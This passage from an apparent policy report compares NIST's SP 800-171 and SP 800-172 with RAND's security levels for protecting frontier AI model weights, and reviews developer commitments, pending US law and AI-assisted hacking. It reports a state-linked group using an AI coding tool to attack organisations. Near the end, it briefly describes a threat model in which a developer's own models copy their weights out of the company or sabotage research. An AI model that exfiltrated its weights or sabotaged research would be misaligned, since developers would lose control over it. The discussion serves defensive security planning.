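| Several people approve access to the weights | Enhanced (03.01.01E) |
| Fake model weights serve as decoys | Enhanced (03.13.08E) |
| Outside specialists simulate attacks | Enhanced (03.12.01E) |
| A structured programme against insider threats | None, though the baseline requires training on the subject |
| Limits on outgoing data | None |

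Four of the seven measures come from SP 800-172, the tier NIST wrote with advanced persistent threats in mind, and two come from neither tier. A developer that relied on SP 800-171 alone against criminals would therefore do less to stop them than Anthropic planned to do in 2024.

Anthropic has promised much less about defending against states. Its current policy commits it to keeping ASL-3 protections or something at least as strong, and names RAND's SL4 only in its recommendations for the whole industry. Those recommendations apply to models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and to models that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* contrasts this with the old policy, under which the company had promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required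 protections in place. Anthropic argues that a developer that stopped while others continued would fall behind, and the least careful companies would set the pace.

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) aims to make a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, mainly to measure how much the security measures would slow its staff. It had not put the same effort into physical security. It also planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon.

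Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends levels from about SL2, for models that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks, to about SL4, for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) bases security on what a model can do and does not rank attackers. It requires stronger controls for models with "High" capability, and for "Critical" capability it says that OpenAI will halt development until the company has specified adequate controls. None of the three companies defines its levels by SP 800-171 or SP 800-172, and Anthropic's current policy mentions neither.

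### The case against

NIST assigns its tiers by the value of the information rather than by the type of attacker. This matters less for weights than for drawings, because the most capable models are likely to interest the most capable thieves. But a less valuable model can still be dangerous. A small model trained on biological data might earn little money yet be very useful to somebody who wants to make a pathogen. A company that put only its most valuable models in the upper tier could leave that one in the lower tier.

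A second objection is that nobody can undo a theft of weights. The same is true of a stolen drawing of a missile bracket, but that thief still has to build the missile. Someone who steals weights has a finished product and needs only the hardware to run it. The commercial loss shrinks as newer models appear, but a model that can help someone make a weapon will still be able to do so in ten years.

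This changes how much failure is acceptable at the lower tier. The Defense Department can lose drawings from a few contractors a year and still be better off than if it had protected none of them. But suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each hold a model that could help with a biological weapon, and that each has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 41%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 1% by improving its security, the overall chance falls only to 35%. One developer's move to a higher tier therefore achieves little for dangers of this kind unless the others follow.

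The hardest objection is that states may want the leading models from the beginning, so that no important model belongs in the lower tier. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company whose models are close to doing AI research without people. A state that stole such a model could use it to build better ones. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The SL5 draft is meant to make its level of protection possible by 2028 or 2029. If both dates are right, the models that most need protection from states will exist for a year or more before anyone can fully protect them.

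Even SL4 may then be too low. *The Checklist*, an essay on what AI safety will require, proposes that early transformative AI (systems that could change the world economy) should be protected against all but the most sophisticated state attacks. A reader replied that this would stop routine state operations but not top-priority ones, even though the essay itself predicts that such weights will be among the most sought-after resources in the world. The reply seems right that the goal is too low. SL4 would still help, because RAND thinks that even the leading states can run only a handful of top-priority operations at once, and a developer that forces a state to use one of them has made the theft much less likely.

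Despite this objection, SP 800-171 is of some use against every attacker. States use phishing and forgotten accounts when these work, as they did at the defense contractor that CISA investigated. A developer's office laptops also matter more than a contractor's, because researchers use them to write code that runs on the weights. A developer would still be wrong to assume that only criminals want a certain model and apply only SP 800-171.

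### Laws and standards in preparation

Congress has told the Defense Department to extend its contractor rules to AI. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), became law on December 18, 2025. It requires a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires, and explicitly includes their model weights, source code and training data. The framework must draw on NIST's 800 series where feasible and extend existing programmes such as CMMC. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) interprets the section as requiring the department to add the finished framework to both the defense purchasing rules and CMMC.

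The law could cover weights that the present rules do not. A model that a company trains for its own business is not CUI, but if the department acquires the model, its weights fall within the definition in section 1513. The obligation would apply to whoever develops, deploys, stores or hosts the system under an agreement with the department, which could include a cloud provider. A developer with no defense contracts would have no duty under the law.

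The section also has tiers, but unlike NIST's, they are based partly on the attacker. The department must use risk assessments and threat reports to prioritize the most capable AI systems that hackers may want most. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, a category that covers classified and military networks. NIST did not write SP 800-172 for such systems, so to satisfy this part of the law, the department would have to add stronger requirements for AI developers than those in CMMC Level 3.

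The department must also weigh these benefits against the cost of slowing AI development. The law gives no deadline for the framework itself, only for a progress update to Congress, which was due by June 16, 2026. Four weeks after that date, the department suspended most of the CMMC programme that the framework is supposed to extend. As of early December 2026, contractors have no AI-specific requirements from section 1513 to follow. (A neighbouring provision, section 1512, requires a security policy for the AI that the department itself uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.)

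NIST is developing voluntary guidance in the form of overlays, which are lists of changes that adapt a standard set of controls to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) plans five: one for generative AI, one for predictive AI, two for AI agents and one for AI developers. The project got this name in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The developer overlay would be the most relevant to weights. NIST intends it to connect SP 800-53 controls with the parts of a model that matter most for security.

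NIST had hoped to publish the first COSAiS draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but in December 2026 the newest document on the project's page was still an outline from January. That outline, NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), assumes that an organisation already has the full moderate set of SP 800-53 controls in place. NIST left more than half of that set out of SP 800-171, so a developer that had met only SP 800-171 would have to add the missing controls before it could use the overlay as NIST intends.

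The SL5 draft is also an overlay on SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues chose an overlay because high-security organisations already know the catalogue, and because it shows only what SL5 adds. For the remaining controls, they plan to start from the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which covers cloud systems holding information classified up to Secret. Their building rules come from the standards for rooms where intelligence agencies handle classified material. In effect, they are adapting rules for classified systems to private companies, whereas a developer that relied on SP 800-172 would start from rules for unclassified systems and add to them.

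The draft is version 0.1, published in March 2026, and is not binding. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though the draft says they don't necessarily endorse all of it. Its largest open question about people is whether a company can vet its own staff well enough. It proposes five levels of background checks and monitoring but expresses doubt that these can replace government clearances, which a private company cannot issue. SP 800-172 would not help here because NIST's 2025 draft of it withdrew the enhanced screening requirement.

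### Whether AI-assisted hacking erases the line

The distinction between criminals and states depends partly on skilled labour being scarce. RAND describes a typical criminal syndicate as having ten people and a standard state operation as having 100. If AI can do the work of the other 90, a syndicate could attempt operations that only a state can carry out now.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. The group relied mostly on publicly available hacking tools, and the model sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

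The case supports the worry about criminals more than the worry about states. A state group saved labour by using a product that anyone could subscribe to, so a criminal group could have tried the same. But most of the attacks failed, and the evidence is one company's account of what it saw on its own service.

Later models are better at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software, because it judged the model too capable at hacking for a general release. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Also in June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that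 passed some requests to a weaker model.

A model that is good at exploiting flaws is most dangerous to companies that are slow to fix the ones other people have already found. Revision 2 of SP 800-171 lets contractors decide what counts as a "timely" repair. Taking several weeks may have been defensible when few criminals could write an exploit quickly, but it would be much harder to defend now. A model that was equally good at finding unknown flaws would do more to narrow the gap between criminal syndicates and states, because RAND's experts saw a ready supply of such flaws as one of a state's main advantages.

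Even a moderate improvement in attackers' tools adds up when a company relies on several barriers. Suppose AI raises a criminal group's chance of getting through each barrier from 50% to 70%, and the barriers fail independently:

| Barriers | Chance of getting through before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 49% |
| 4 | 6% | 24% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 6% |

Eight barriers still protect far better than two, but a company would need roughly twice as many barriers as before to return to its old level of risk.

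Defenders gain from the same tools, and a large AI developer gains more than most. It can search its own code for flaws with models that outsiders don't have yet. It can also have AI read every log, so having too few analysts would no longer be a reason to leave logs unread. Anthropic wants to have central records of all its important development work by January 2027, with AI checking them for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also built an automated system to attack the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The system did at least as well as the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days where people had taken weeks or months. A similar system could test the separate defences that protect the weights.

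Governments hope for the same advantage. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 executive order that directs agencies to modernise their networks with advanced AI tools. A small machine shop is worse off. It may get better security products, but it still needs somebody to install the fixes they recommend, and attackers can use AI to search thousands of such firms for ones that haven't installed them.

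AI therefore seems to be blurring the line between criminals and states for attacks through software, but mostly not for other attacks. Language models don't give attackers physical access to a data centre, and they help only a little with placing an agent on a developer's staff for two years. States also still have more legal cover and better access to intercepted communications. Measures such as memory protection and threat hunting should move from the upper tier to the lower one, because criminals increasingly have the abilities that used to justify reserving these measures for a few critical programs.

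The developer's own AI systems are a further threat that neither tier covers. Thiergart and colleagues want future versions of their standard to deal with models that try to copy their own weights out of the company or sabotage its research. They treat such a model as a kind of insider, and expect many of the defences against states to work against it too. But an AI agent that writes training code may already have more access than most employees, and background checks and citizenship rules don't apply to it.

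### Possible mappings to RAND's levels

A developer that wanted to state its position on RAND's scale by reference to NIST's documents could choose a cautious or a generous reading of each:

| Mapping | What it assumes | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-171 to SL2 | The developer sets strict values, keeps the weights on servers and adds hardware login keys | Reasonable |
| SP 800-171 to SL3 | Ordinary barriers are enough to stop a syndicate with ten professionals and $1 million | Too generous |
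| SP 800-172 to SL3 | The developer adopts a broad selection of the requirements and adds an insider threat programme | Reasonable |
| SP 800-172 to SL4 | The developer adopts every requirement strictly, adds hardware limits on outgoing data and confidential computing, and faces states mainly through software | Possible for software attacks, not for the rest |

RAND gives some support for mapping SP 800-171 to SL3, since it names the document at that level, but only as one measure among many. Anthropic's plan for ASL-3 also suggests that the baseline is not enough. The plan drew more from NIST's enhanced tier than from the baseline and still did not cover sophisticated insiders.

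Whether SP 800-172 maps to SL4 depends most on which edition is used and which requirements are selected. The mapping cannot be defended for the 24 requirements in CMMC Level 3, which leave out decoys and two-person approval. It is plausible only for something close to the full 2026 list, with parameter values chosen to withstand an attack by 100 people working for a year. Neither document reasonably maps to SL5.

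All four mappings also assume that someone competent has checked the developer's work. The Defense Department has suspended most independent assessments even for its own contractors, and no public body assesses AI developers against SP 800-172. A developer could hire a private assessor, but the developer would then choose the scope, the values in the requirements and who judges the result.
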